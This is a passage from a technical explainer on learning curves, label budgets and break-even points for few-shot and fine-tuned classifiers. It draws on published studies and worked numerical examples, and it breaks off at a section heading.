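Here n is the number of labels and γ is negative. The offset α is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The second term is the error that more labels can remove, where η sets its size and γ sets how fast it falls. Theory usually suggests γ = −0.5, which means that using four times as many labels halves the removable error. With γ = −0.25, halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Counting shots per class instead of total labels changes η but not α or γ.

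Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) fitted this formula to 16 image classifiers in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*. They predicted the error at 400 training images per class from results at 25 to 200, and were typically off by about 0.85 points. Predicting the error at twice the largest measured size is therefore feasible when the curve is smooth.

Longer extrapolations are much riskier because very different values of α, η and γ can fit the same measurements. In this invented example, a team has measured the error at 16, 64 and 256 labels.

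| Labels | Curve A: α = 10, η = 60, γ = −0.5 | Curve B: α = 0, η = 45.5, γ = −0.216 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 64 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| 256 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 1,024 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| 16,384 | 10.5 | 5.6 |

The two curves differ by at most about a point over the measured range, less than the uncertainty of most few-shot scores. But with 16,384 labels, one predicts nearly twice the error of the other. The estimate of α also varied widely when Hoiem and colleagues repeatedly refitted a curve to four resampled points.

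They suggest reporting two more stable numbers, the error e_N at a chosen size N and the data-reliance β_N, which measures how strongly the error depends on the amount of data:

β_N = −2 × η × γ × N^γ

e(d × N) ≈ e_N + (1 ÷ √d − 1) × β_N

where d is the factor by which the number of labels changes. For curve A at 256 labels, the error is 13.75 and β_N is 3.75. With four times the labels, the estimated error is 13.75 − 0.5 × 3.75, or 11.9.

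Other formulas sometimes fit learning curves better than a power law does. Viering and Loog describe a comparison on 121 datasets in which an exponential curve fitted best on 64 and a power law with an offset fitted best on 13. They conclude that no single formula fits all learning curves.

Some curves are nearly flat at first. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) describes a small-data region, before the power law begins, where models do no better than guessing. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 labels. Some tasks improved with the first 50 labels, while others showed almost no gain with small training sets and then jumped. The zero-shot score did not predict which pattern a task would follow. A team that stopped labelling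 because its curve was flat at 200 labels might have stopped just before the jump.

Je and Raffel try to predict the curve from 32 labelled examples on which the model is unsure. They calculate how each example would change the weights and measure how similar the changes are. From this they estimate the area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.086. Three simpler measures predicted poorly, with errors of 0.124 to 0.133, which are probably close to what a team would get by assuming that its task is average. The method is promising, but someone must first measure full curves on many other tasks with the same model. The method also assumes that 5,000 labels are enough to reach about human performance, but on two broad exam datasets the model was still below 75% of human performance with 10,000.

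*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) reports that the slope of the curve at 50 examples correlates strongly with final performance for models that classify chest X-rays. A hospital could use this slope to help decide which models or diseases are worth labelling more examples for. But even when the correlation is strong across many curves, the prediction for any one curve can have a large error.

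### Curves that get worse

People usually expect extra labels to help, and each one to help less than the last. An error curve is monotone if it always falls, and also convex if the gains steadily shrink. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested these expectations on a large database of learning curves for tabular data. On 72 carefully selected datasets, 11.1% of the curves were significantly non-monotone and 10.3% were significantly non-convex, with 14.3% showing at least one of the two.

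They trained each learner 25 times at every size, on different splits of the data. To test whether a curve was monotone, they found the two sizes between which the mean error rose most and compared the 25 pairs of scores with a one-sided paired t-test. Picking the worst pair of sizes makes false positives more likely, so they divided the 5% significance level by the number of possible pairs of sizes (a Bonferroni correction). With 20 sizes there are 190 pairs, so the p-value must be below 0.00026. To test for convexity, they found the largest bulge above a straight line between two points on the curve and corrected for the number of possible triples of sizes.

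The correction is strict, so the test probably misses some real violations. But the 25 splits reuse the same data and are less independent than a t-test assumes, which makes false alarms more likely. The 14% also depends on the choice of learners. Across all 265 datasets, the rate was 58% for one kind of support vector machine, 28% for small neural networks and 3% for random forests.

In 4.4% of the curves, the error fell, rose to a peak and fell again, a pattern called peaking. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical classifier, tends to peak when the number of training examples is close to the number of features. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) links this to instability. For closely related classifiers, the calculation divides by very small quantities that the data determine poorly, so small errors have large effects.

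Many of the neural networks' peaks arose because the training set size wasn't a multiple of the batch size. The last batch could then contain a single example, and training went badly. The same thing could happen in fine-tuning, for example with 49 labels and a batch size of 16. A sharp drop at one size is a good reason to check the batches before looking for a deeper explanation.

Another 7.1% of the curves dipped: the error rose and hadn't recovered by the largest size. Loog and Viering explain that a dip can last only if the model can't represent the best rule and training minimises something other than the reported metric. Fine-tuning normally meets the second condition, because it minimises a loss while the tester reports accuracy. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dips might disappear on longer curves.

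Two curves cross when one method does better with few labels and the other does better with many. Viering and Loog cite a comparison by Perlich and colleagues in which the curves for logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with the simpler logistic regression ahead on small training sets. Crossings make pilot studies unreliable. Yan and colleagues tested a common shortcut that trains every candidate on a little data, drops the worst and continues with the rest. The shortcut found the best learner less often when the candidates' curves tended to cross.

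These rates do not apply to fine-tuned language models. The database covers mostly classical learners on tabular data, run with default settings, and Yan and colleagues did not test whether tuning the settings would remove the problems. Some of Je and Raffel's flat-then-rising curves would probably count as non-convex, but nobody has run the same test on them.

Lucca's results suggest that fine-tuned models can also lose accuracy as labels are added. Tev1-0.8B's accuracy fell from 78.5% with 400 labels to 74.1% with 587. In a preliminary study with a different model, accuracy fell from 75.8% with 300 labels to 73.4% with all the labels, while logistic regression kept improving. The second decline makes the first more convincing, but both come from the same inbox, and the first is a difference of six emails.

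### Plotting the best score so far

Some researchers plot the best score achieved with a given number of labels or fewer, so their curves never fall. Le Scao and Rush did this when they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with and without task-specific prompts. Je and Raffel also replaced any score that dropped with the earlier, better one, although they say declines were rare. They argue that a practitioner whose model got worse with more data would train on less.

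The table applies this method to Lucca's accuracy figures for Tev1-0.8B.

| Labels | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 587 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 52.6 | 49.3 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| Best so far | 52.6 | 52.6 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

The second row doesn't show the drop below the zero-shot score or the decline at the end, so a reader would conclude that the last 187 labels did no harm.

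Plotting the best score so far can also make noise look like improvement. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% at every training-set size, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. With one run per size, the expected best score so far is 71.7% after two sizes, 73.1% after four and 74.3% after eight. The curve appears to show steady learning, although the added labels have not improved accuracy.

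Je and Raffel's argument is sound if the practitioner can tell which training size was best. That takes validation labels, which count towards the budget, and a small validation set will often lead to the wrong choice. It is better to plot the measured means. A tester who wants to show the benefit of discarding labels can add a second line showing the test score at the training size chosen on validation data.

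### Limits within the measured range

A well-measured curve can't show why one method beats another. Lucca's logistic regression beat the fine-tuned models at every budget on the three yes-or-no questions that trigger an email agent's actions. Only the logistic regression gave rare classes extra weight in training, and it read whole emails while the fine-tuned models read at most 1,024 tokens. Either difference could have caused the gap, and so could the starting models. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time, as Mosbach and colleagues did when they kept 1,000 examples and changed only the number of updates.

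The curve also doesn't apply to other data. Bornschein and colleagues' averages combine very different tasks. During training, the 27B model with the combined method averaged 99% on questions about the order of events and 5% on multi-step arithmetic. A bank's result on its own messages could therefore be higher or lower than the average. Even on one task, the curve describes only items like those in the test set, so a new kind of customer or a new labelling policy could change its height and shape.

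A shot-count curve shows an average over training samples, but a team usually has only one sample. In the ultrasound study, the spread between samples fell from 12.87 mm to 5.72 mm as the training sets grew, so models trained on different sets of the largest size still differed noticeably. Suppose accuracy averages 70% with 48 labels and 72% with 96, with a standard deviation of 4 points at both sizes. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a model trained on a fresh sample of 96 will do worse than one trained on a separate sample of 48 about 36% of the time. Adding 48 labels to the original sample would usually make a drop in accuracy less likely, but the team could still end up with a worse model.

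## Converting a difference in scores into a number of labels

Shot-count curves let a tester convert a difference in scores between two models into a number of labels. A bank can price those labels and decide whether to pay for more labelling, which it can't do if it knows only that one model beats another by three points. Researchers use three measures that make this conversion, and a fourth that gives a percentage instead.

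| Measure | What it compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even point | One fixed score and one curve | How many labels does a trained model need to match a zero-shot or few-shot competitor? |
| Average data advantage | Two curves | How many fewer labels does one training method need than another, averaged over a range of scores? |
| Effective data transferred | A pretrained model and the same model trained from scratch | How much training data did pretraining replace? |
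| Share of the gap closed | Three scores | How much of the improvement available from full labelling has a small labelled set already delivered? |

### Finding a break-even point

In an invented example, a language model with no labels scores 74 on the bank's messages. The bank's own classifier scores 68 with 64 labels and 76 with 256, so the break-even point lies somewhere in between. The target of 74 is three-quarters of the way from 68 to 76, so the tester moves three-quarters of the way from 64 to 256. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling covers the same distance, the estimate is

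64 × (256 ÷ 64)^0.75 = 181 labels

and on a linear axis it is

64 + 0.75 × (256 − 64) = 208 labels.

The logarithmic estimate is usually better, because accuracy tends to rise by similar amounts with each doubling of the number of labels. *Nothing from Something* (2026) uses it to estimate how many arithmetic examples an untrained model would need to match one pretrained on text. But the bank has measured accuracy only at 64 and 256 labels. If accuracy stays flat up to 200 labels and then jumps, both formulas will give wrong estimates, although the true number will still lie between 64 and 256.

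An error in the zero-shot score matters more than the choice of axis. An error of ±2 points, roughly the 95% margin from a test set of 1,850 messages, turns the estimate of 181 labels into a range of 128 to 256. This is because the classifier gains four points each time the number of labels doubles, so two points equal half a doubling. If it gained one point per doubling, the same error would equal two doublings in each direction, and the range would be 45 to 724. Break-even points are therefore least reliable where the curve is flat, and the break-even point for a strong zero-shot model is often there. Testing both models on the same messages reduces this error.

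Sometimes there is no break-even point. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model T5 on 32 to 2,048 labelled examples and compared it with GPT-3's published few-shot scores. A version of T5 less than 1/200 the size of GPT-3 matched it on RTE with 128 labels and came within half a point on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, the same T5 model answered 12.0% of questions correctly with 32 labels and 10.7% with 2,048, while GPT-3 answered 71.2%. TriviaQA questions depend on facts learned in pretraining, which labelled answers to other questions rarely supply.

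### How much a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush introduced the average data advantage to compare two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large. One added a generic classification layer on top of the model. The other put the input into a prompt and trained the model to fill in an answer word such as "yes" or "no".

The calculation starts with the band of scores that both curves reach. At each score in the band, the horizontal distance between the curves is the number of labels that the better method saves. Averaging that distance over the band gives

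average data advantage = area between the curves within the band ÷ height of the band

The area is in labels times points and the height is in points, so the result is in labels. The area counts as negative where the other method scores higher.

In this invented example, method A reaches 70% with 50 labels and 80% with 500, while method B needs 100 and 1,000. With straight lines between the points, A's saving grows steadily from 50 labels at 70% to 500 at 80%. Dividing the area between the lines (2,750) by the height of the band (10 points) gives an average advantage of 275 labels. This average doesn't show that B always needs twice as many labels as A, and it would mislead a team aiming for 70%, which would save only 50.

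On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Le Scao and Rush put the prompt's advantage at 3,506 labels. It was 752 on BoolQ, 282 on RTE and 90 on CB. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the advantage was −424, meaning the prompt hurt performance. MNLI has almost 393,000 labelled examples, so a prompt can save far more labels there than on a small dataset like CB, which has only 250.

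The MNLI figure has a standard deviation of 536, calculated by leaving out one of the four runs of each method in turn. Those recalculations share most of their runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty. The curves show the best score so far rather than the mean. Stretching the accuracy scale near the top increased the prompt's advantage on some tasks and reduced it on others.

As a control, Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names. On MNLI, the altered prompt was still worth about 3,355 labels compared with the generic layer, so the meaning of the answer words contributed little. On CB, it was worth only 12 labels, compared with 90 for the original prompt.

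### What CLIP's zero-shot score is worth

In 2021, CLIP's developers estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier trained on CLIP's own image features would need to match CLIP's zero-shot score. They trained classifiers with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled images per class and with the full training set, then interpolated between the results on a logarithmic scale. The median break-even point was 5.4 labels per class and the mean was 20.8, with individual datasets ranging from less than one label per class to 184.

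The mean is almost four times the median because about a fifth of the datasets needed many labels. On EuroSAT and a collection of flower photographs, zero-shot CLIP did worse than a classifier trained on one image per class. On ImageNet, the break-even point was 16 labels per class, or 16,000 labels for its 1,000 classes.

These figures compare two classifiers built on the same features, one from text and one from labelled images. On average, zero-shot CLIP matched a 4-shot classifier built on CLIP's own features, but it roughly matched the best 16-shot classifier built on features from other publicly available models. The same zero-shot score therefore appeared to be worth four times as many labels in the second comparison.

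### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared models pretrained on English text with models of the same size trained from scratch, and measured how well both predicted computer code in Python. Effective data transferred is the extra Python that the from-scratch model would have needed to reach the pretrained model's loss. When fine-tuning data were scarce, it followed a power law:

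D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 142 million characters of effective data transferred, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues estimated a multiple of about 1,000 from the measured curves for this case, so even a good fit can be off by a factor of two. With ten times as much Python, effective data transferred grows by only half, and the multiple drops from 475 to 72. Pretraining therefore adds the most data, relative to what a team already has, when the team has very little.

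The measure becomes unreliable when data is plentiful, because the two curves almost coincide and a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in data. Small models with very large amounts of Python did better when trained from scratch, which makes the transferred data negative.

These figures are in characters of unlabelled code, not labels. The coefficients also don't carry over to other tasks. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pointed out that the original work covered only English to Python, and fitted a related formula to five other datasets. One term in that formula describes how much a task would still depend on its own data after unlimited pretraining. It ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for a made-up encyclopaedia. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the measure to heart recordings and finds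 that pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks, most of all for the task closest to the pretraining.

### Average break-even points and variance

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) asked how many labels a small fine-tuned model needs to beat a large general one. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on eight datasets, with 100 runs at each training-set size, and compared the results with those of models such as GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.

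They report two break-even points. At the lower one, the fine-tuned model's mean score begins to exceed the general model's. At the higher one, the fine-tuned model's mean minus one standard deviation begins to exceed the general model's mean plus one standard deviation. If the two scores are independent and roughly normal with equal standard deviations, a single fine-tuned run at the higher point has about an 8% chance of scoring below a single run of the general model.

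The table gives both points for the best model of each kind.

| Dataset | Classes | Against zero-shot prompting: mean | Against zero-shot prompting: with variance | Against in-context learning: mean | Against in-context learning: with variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | never |
| BoolQ | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | never |
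| AG News | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| TREC | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | never |
| DBPedia | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The paper's main result is that fine-tuned models need 100 labels on average, and that allowing for variance raises the number by 100 to 200%. The average is a poor guide to any one task. In the table, the median for zero-shot prompting is 195 labels and the mean is 680, and no dataset is close to 100. On SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant, fine-tuning overtakes in-context learning on average with 50 labels, but even the full set of about 15,000 isn't enough after allowing for variance.

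### How many labels it takes to overtake Jev

Iqbal and colleagues carried out the most detailed recent study of label budgets in late 2026. They tested Jev, a zero-shot classifier released in September 2026, which takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They compared it with three trained models: DeBERTa-v3-large, a logistic regression on word counts, and Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA correction on a compressed copy of the model.

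DeBERTa and the logistic regression were trained on 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 labels, on 5,000 where the dataset was large enough, and on the full training set. For these two models, there were five random subsets at each size below the full set. Qwen was trained on 100, 500 and 2,500 labels, with three subsets at each size. Each subset had roughly the same class proportions as the full training set.

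The break-even point here is the smallest tested number of labels at which the whole 95% interval for the trained model's lead in macro-F1 is above zero. The interval accounts for variation from the choice of both training subset and test items. Iqbal and colleagues report the break-even point as a range, from the last tested number of labels that did not meet this criterion to the first that did.

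| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro-F1 | DeBERTa | Logistic regression | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 0.514 | 100–250 | 500–1,000 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 0.752 | 250–500 | not reached | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (question types) | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000–2,500 | not reached | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (assistant requests) | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500–5,000 | not reached | 500–2,500 |
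| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 150 | 0.978 | not reached | not reached | 500–2,500 |

On CLINC150, DeBERTa trained on all 14,939 labels led Jev by 0.4 points, but the interval, from −0.07 to 0.8, includes zero, so the result is a tie. Linear interpolation between the average scores would still give a break-even point of about 12,400 labels, but a tie doesn't support such a precise estimate.

DeBERTa needed more labels on the datasets with more classes, possibly because a fixed number of labels provides fewer examples per class when there are 150 classes than when there are three. But Jev also left less room for improvement on the assistant requests than on hate speech, which could explain the difference too. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the two explanations.

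To build the short lists of options for the assistant requests, Iqbal and colleagues divided CLINC150's classes into eight fixed groups and HWU64's into three, and offered only the group containing the right answer. They had first tried offering the right label alongside its nearest neighbours, but a classifier could then identify the right label from the list alone, without seeing the request, for 97.6% of CLINC150's items. The fixed groups solve that problem, but in practice the right group isn't known in advance. When a simple classifier chose the group, it was wrong on 6 to 7% of items, and every model lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy.

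Contamination could also have made the break-even points too high. For instance, more than half of HWU64's test texts appear in another public dataset, and Jev may have been trained on some of those texts.

### Choosing settings inside the budget

The ranges in the table don't include validation labels. Iqbal and colleagues used a full validation set to choose settings and stopping points at every training size. For hate speech, that set contained 1,921 labelled posts, in addition to the 100 to 250 labels reported.

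They then repeated the experiment under stricter rules, training each model on 80% of its labels and using the other 20% to make every choice. All ten results for DeBERTa and logistic regression stayed the same.

Qwen's result on CLINC150 changed. With 2,500 labels and the large validation set, it led Jev by 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.8. When its settings had to be chosen within the 2,500 labels, it trailed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.3, so it never clearly overtook Jev. On TREC-6, the result shifted in Qwen's favor. Its lead with 500 labels rose by half a point, from 2.6 to 3.1, which was just enough to lift the bottom of the interval above zero and lower the break-even range from 500–2,500 labels to 100–500.

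The range can stay the same even when the curve changes a lot. On HWU64, DeBERTa needed between 2,500 and 5,000 labels to get clearly ahead of Jev in both the original experiment and the stricter one. But a bank with only 1,000 labels would get very different results. At that size, DeBERTa scored 66.8 in the original experiment and 87.3 in the stricter one, only about 3.5 points behind Jev. The original training schedule had probably stopped too early with 1,000 labels, and the stricter experiment changed the schedule as well as the selection.

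### The share of the gap closed

The share of the gap closed places a few-shot score between a zero-shot score and a fully supervised one:

share closed = (few-shot score − zero-shot score) ÷ (fully supervised score − zero-shot score)

In an invented example, the zero-shot score is 74, the few-shot score is 80 and the fully supervised score is 86, so the few labels close 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, of the gap between the zero-shot and fully supervised scores. If the few-shot score is wrong by up to one point in either direction, the share is between 42% and 58%.

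Now suppose the fully supervised model scores only 76 and the few-shot model 75. The share is again 50%, but an error of up to one point in the few-shot score can now move it anywhere from 0% to 100%. An error in the fully supervised score can be worse, because the share is undefined if the gap is zero.

Iqbal and colleagues' results on CLINC150 show how unstable the percentage of the gap closed can be. If Jev provides the zero-shot score and DeBERTa with all the labels provides the fully supervised one, the gap is 0.4 points. Qwen with 2,500 labels closed 100% of it in the original experiment and −50% in the stricter one. A difference of 0.6 points in macro-F1 therefore changed the result by 150 percentage points. DeBERTa with 5,000 labels closed −275%, although it was only 1.1 points behind Jev.

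The share can also exceed 100%, because the fully supervised score is one model's result and not necessarily the highest possible. On financial sentiment, fully trained DeBERTa was 11.1 points ahead of Jev and Qwen with 2,500 labels was 12.3 points ahead, so Qwen closed 111% of the gap. It is safer to print all three scores beside the share, and to leave the share out when the interval for the gap includes zero.

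### Why no model is worth a fixed number of labels

To match Jev on HWU64, DeBERTa needs 2,500 to 5,000 labels and a fine-tuned Qwen needs 500 to 2,500. Logistic regression falls short of Jev even with all 7,871 labels in the training set. Jev's predictions were the same in all three comparisons, so the estimates differ only because the baselines do.

The differences are largest at the start of the curves. With 100 labels, DeBERTa was 62 points behind Jev on HWU64, while Qwen was only 3 points behind. Qwen could use the names and descriptions of the options before it was trained on any labels, so fine-tuning mostly refined that ability. DeBERTa had to learn each of the 64 classes from one or two examples.

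The number of labels needed also depends on which zero-shot model the fine-tuned model is compared with. TREC appears in both of the recent studies. Pecher and colleagues' fine-tuned models overtook the best zero-shot prompting with about 30 labels, while in Iqbal and colleagues' study DeBERTa's average score overtook Jev's at about 765. The studies used different classifiers and training schedules, so the 25-fold difference can't all be due to better zero-shot models, but some of it probably is. Pecher and colleagues also found that tasks with two classes needed far more labels than tasks with several, while Iqbal and colleagues found roughly the reverse.

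A zero-shot model is worth fewer labels when it is compared with a stronger classifier. Grushina and colleagues describe mid-sized and large language models without labels as comparable to TabPFN-3 Plus, the specialised model for tables, with 16 labelled rows. But all of the language models scored below it on average, so by this comparison they were worth fewer than 16 labels, assuming that TabPFN's accuracy rises with more rows. A weaker classifier might have needed hundreds of labels to reach the same scores.

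Even with both models fixed, the number of labels can change a thousandfold depending on whether it includes all labeled examples or only the positive ones. *EventGPT* (2026) tests a model trained to predict the next event in bank customers' histories. For the most common kind of event it was asked to forecast, a conventional classifier needed 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen customer-months to beat the model's zero-shot score, and for three others it needed 30,000 to 300,000. Most of those were negative examples, and counting only the positive ones, the zero-shot score was worth about 50 to 400 labels. The smaller count suits a bank that already has a file of confirmed cases, but a bank that must look for them has to label the negative examples too, so the larger count applies.

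A team deciding whether to label should therefore measure the break-even point with the classifier it would deploy, even if another classifier might need fewer labels. On Iqbal and colleagues' graphics card, DeBERTa took 24 to 56 milliseconds per item, while Qwen3.5-4B took 110 to 171 before fine-tuning. A bank with millions of messages to sort might reasonably pay for a few thousand extra labels to run the faster model.

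## Choosing and training the baselines

The choice of baseline affects both how good a few-shot method looks and how many labels it seems to save. With only one baseline, a result usually has several possible explanations. In an invented example, a bank adapts a language model using a new method and 48 labelled messages, and the adapted model scores 80.

| Baseline | Labels | Score | New method's lead | What the lead measures |
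|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model with a good prompt | 0 | 74 | +6 | What the labels and the method add together |
| Same starting model, plain fine-tuning | 48 | 78 | +2 | What the method adds to ordinary training |
| Logistic regression on the starting model's features | 48 | 77 | +3 | What the bank gets for the extra cost |
| Rival few-shot method, same starting model | 48 | 80.5 | −0.5 | Whether the method beats what already exists |
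| Same starting model, plain fine-tuning on all labels | 20,000 | 88 | −8 | What full labelling would add |

Plain fine-tuning would have gained four of the six points over the starting model, so the method itself adds two. A paper that reported only the first row would attribute all six to the method. If a team can run only two baselines, the ones in the first two rows are the most important.

Plain training on the same labels can be hard to beat. Lin and colleagues compared it with five established methods that also learn from unlabelled images, using the same pretrained models and labels. Plain training beat all five in 3 of 12 settings. On photographs of retinas with 40 labels per class, it scored 50.7, while the five methods scored between 24.1 and 44.1.

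The comparison must also be equal in other respects, which can each produce a lead on their own:

- **Tuning effort.** Each method should get the same validation labels and a similar number of trials. The settings themselves should differ, because a learning rate that suits LoRA may ruin full fine-tuning.
- **Model size.** A larger model may win with a worse method.
- **Pretraining data.** Two models of the same size can know very different amounts about the task.
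- **Compute.** A method may train for longer, or run the model many times for each prediction.

### A method that wins or loses with the baseline

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to build classifiers without changing the language model's weights. Claude, an AI system, wrote the program for each task. The program puts a text into several sentences with a blank, such as "It was ___", and runs RoBERTa-large on them. It collects the activations from 12 layers and the model's predictions for the blank, then fits 113 candidate classifiers with standard formulas and uses the best one or an average of several.

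The main baseline was prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains all the model's weights to fill the blank in a prompt with the right word. Every method had 16 labelled examples per class for training and another 16 per class for choosing settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Datasets | New method | Plain fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 development datasets | 90.0 | 84.7 | 86.2 | 90.5 |
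| 6 held-out datasets | 63.8 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 65.2 |

The new method fits a classifier to an unchanged model. On the development datasets, it performs about as well as prompt-based fine-tuning, trailing by half a point (90% interval from −1.9 to 0.9). It leads plain fine-tuning by 5.3 points and LoRA by 3.8, so a comparison with only those two baselines would have suggested that it beats fine-tuning in general.

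Prompts may account for most of the new method's lead over plain fine-tuning. Prompt-based fine-tuning and plain fine-tuning both change the weights, and the main difference between them is the prompt, yet the prompt-based version scores 5.8 points higher. The new method also uses prompts, while plain fine-tuning and LoRA had none, so comparing it with them can't separate the benefit of the prompts from the benefit of leaving the weights unchanged.

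The lead also shrinks as the number of labels grows. Over plain fine-tuning, it was 3.5 points with 64 labels in total, 1.7 with 128 and 0.6 with 512. Plain fine-tuning varied a lot between runs when labels were scarce, and much of the new method's advantage came from avoiding the bad runs.

The held-out datasets are a fairer test because the development datasets shaped the method. Uddin and colleagues went through eight versions and made some decisions after seeing test results. With 512 labels, the earliest version they ran on all 11 development datasets averaged 93.1%, compared with 93.2% for plain fine-tuning and 93.4% for LoRA. The final version averaged 93.8%. The revisions therefore moved the method from slightly behind both baselines to slightly ahead, while for each fine-tuning baseline they chose between two learning rates. They disclose all of this, including 27 ideas that didn't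 help, which is far more than most papers disclose.

On the six held-out datasets, the lead over plain fine-tuning shrinks to 2.4 points, and prompt-based fine-tuning is ahead on five. With so few datasets, none of the planned statistical tests could show that the new method was at least roughly as good as any of its rivals.

The CoLA dataset, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, has a large effect on these averages. Plain fine-tuning scored 69.9% on it and the new method 61.2%. Always giving the more common answer would score 69.1%, so plain fine-tuning may have learned very little there. Without CoLA, the new method would lead plain fine-tuning by 4.6 points and trail prompt-based fine-tuning by 2.3, so the choice of baseline would matter even more.

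The new method also uses more compute. It processes each text 17 times, placing it in a different sentence each time, while the fine-tuned models process it once. On one sentiment dataset with 512 labels, fitting the new method took 8.9 minutes, compared with about four for a fine-tuning baseline with both learning rates. An ensemble of models fine-tuned through different prompts would be closer in compute. For a bank sorting millions of messages, the extra processing would probably rule the method out unless it were clearly more accurate.

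### How strong a simple classifier should be

A probe, a simple classifier on the starting model's features, takes so little compute that any study can include one, but it is easy to build badly. Uddin and colleagues trained several logistic regression probes on the same unchanged model. These are the results with 512 labels.

| Baseline | Development datasets | New method's lead | Held-out datasets | New method's lead |
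|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own guess for the blank | 87.4 | 6.3 | 59.1 | 11.6 |
| Probe on the last layer, no prompt | 87.2 | 6.6 | 63.0 | 7.7 |
| Probe on the last layer, one prompt | 90.1 | 3.7 | 68.8 | 1.9 |
| Probe on 12 layers, 16 prompts | 92.5 | 1.3 | 67.4 | 3.4 |

On the development datasets, giving the probe more layers and prompts as input cut the new method's lead from 6.6 points to 1.3, so most of that lead came from inputs that any classifier could use. On the held-out datasets, however, the probe with one prompt did better than the one with 16. Training both probes is safest, since nobody can tell beforehand which will be stronger on a new task.

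With only 64 labels, the probe without a prompt averaged 77.3% on the development datasets, ten points below the starting model's prediction for the blank (87.3%). A method could therefore beat that probe without learning anything from the labels. Plain fine-tuning scored 87.8%, barely better than the starting model. Validation labels helped to choose some of the starting model's prompts, but its score still shows how good it was before training on the 64 labels.

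### Matching model size

By 2023, several studies had concluded that in-context learning generalizes better than fine-tuning to test items unlike the training examples. Most compared in-context learning in a very large model, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), with fine-tuning of a much smaller one, such as RoBERTa-large (about 350 million). *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with models of equal size.

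The researchers used seven OPT models, which share the same training data and range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model got 16 labelled examples in total from one of two sentence-pair datasets, RTE or MNLI. For fine-tuning, they trained the model through a prompt. They then tested the models on HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, so a model that relies on shared words makes mistakes.

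The table gives fine-tuning's average lead on HANS over ten samples of training examples, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned model | Model with examples in the prompt | Trained on RTE | Trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The first row resembles the earlier studies and supports their conclusion. When the models are the same size, the conclusion no longer holds, and at two of the sizes it reverses. The earlier studies had mostly measured the difference between a large model and a small one.

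Models of the same size can still be compared unfairly. Mosbach and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, and the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model did worse on HANS than the 13-billion-parameter one, so that learning rate may not have suited the largest model. They also used a large labelled evaluation set to choose when to stop fine-tuning, which someone with only 16 labelled examples couldn't do.

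The result doesn't establish that fine-tuning is better in general, either. The tests covered old models and only two kinds of task, and on one of them, paraphrase recognition, most models did worse than always giving the more common answer. Bornschein and colleagues found that the better method for the more recent Gemma-2 models depended on the number of examples, though they tested on items like the training examples. The 2023 study's lasting contribution is its design, which varies the adaptation method while keeping the model fixed.

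### The method or the starting model

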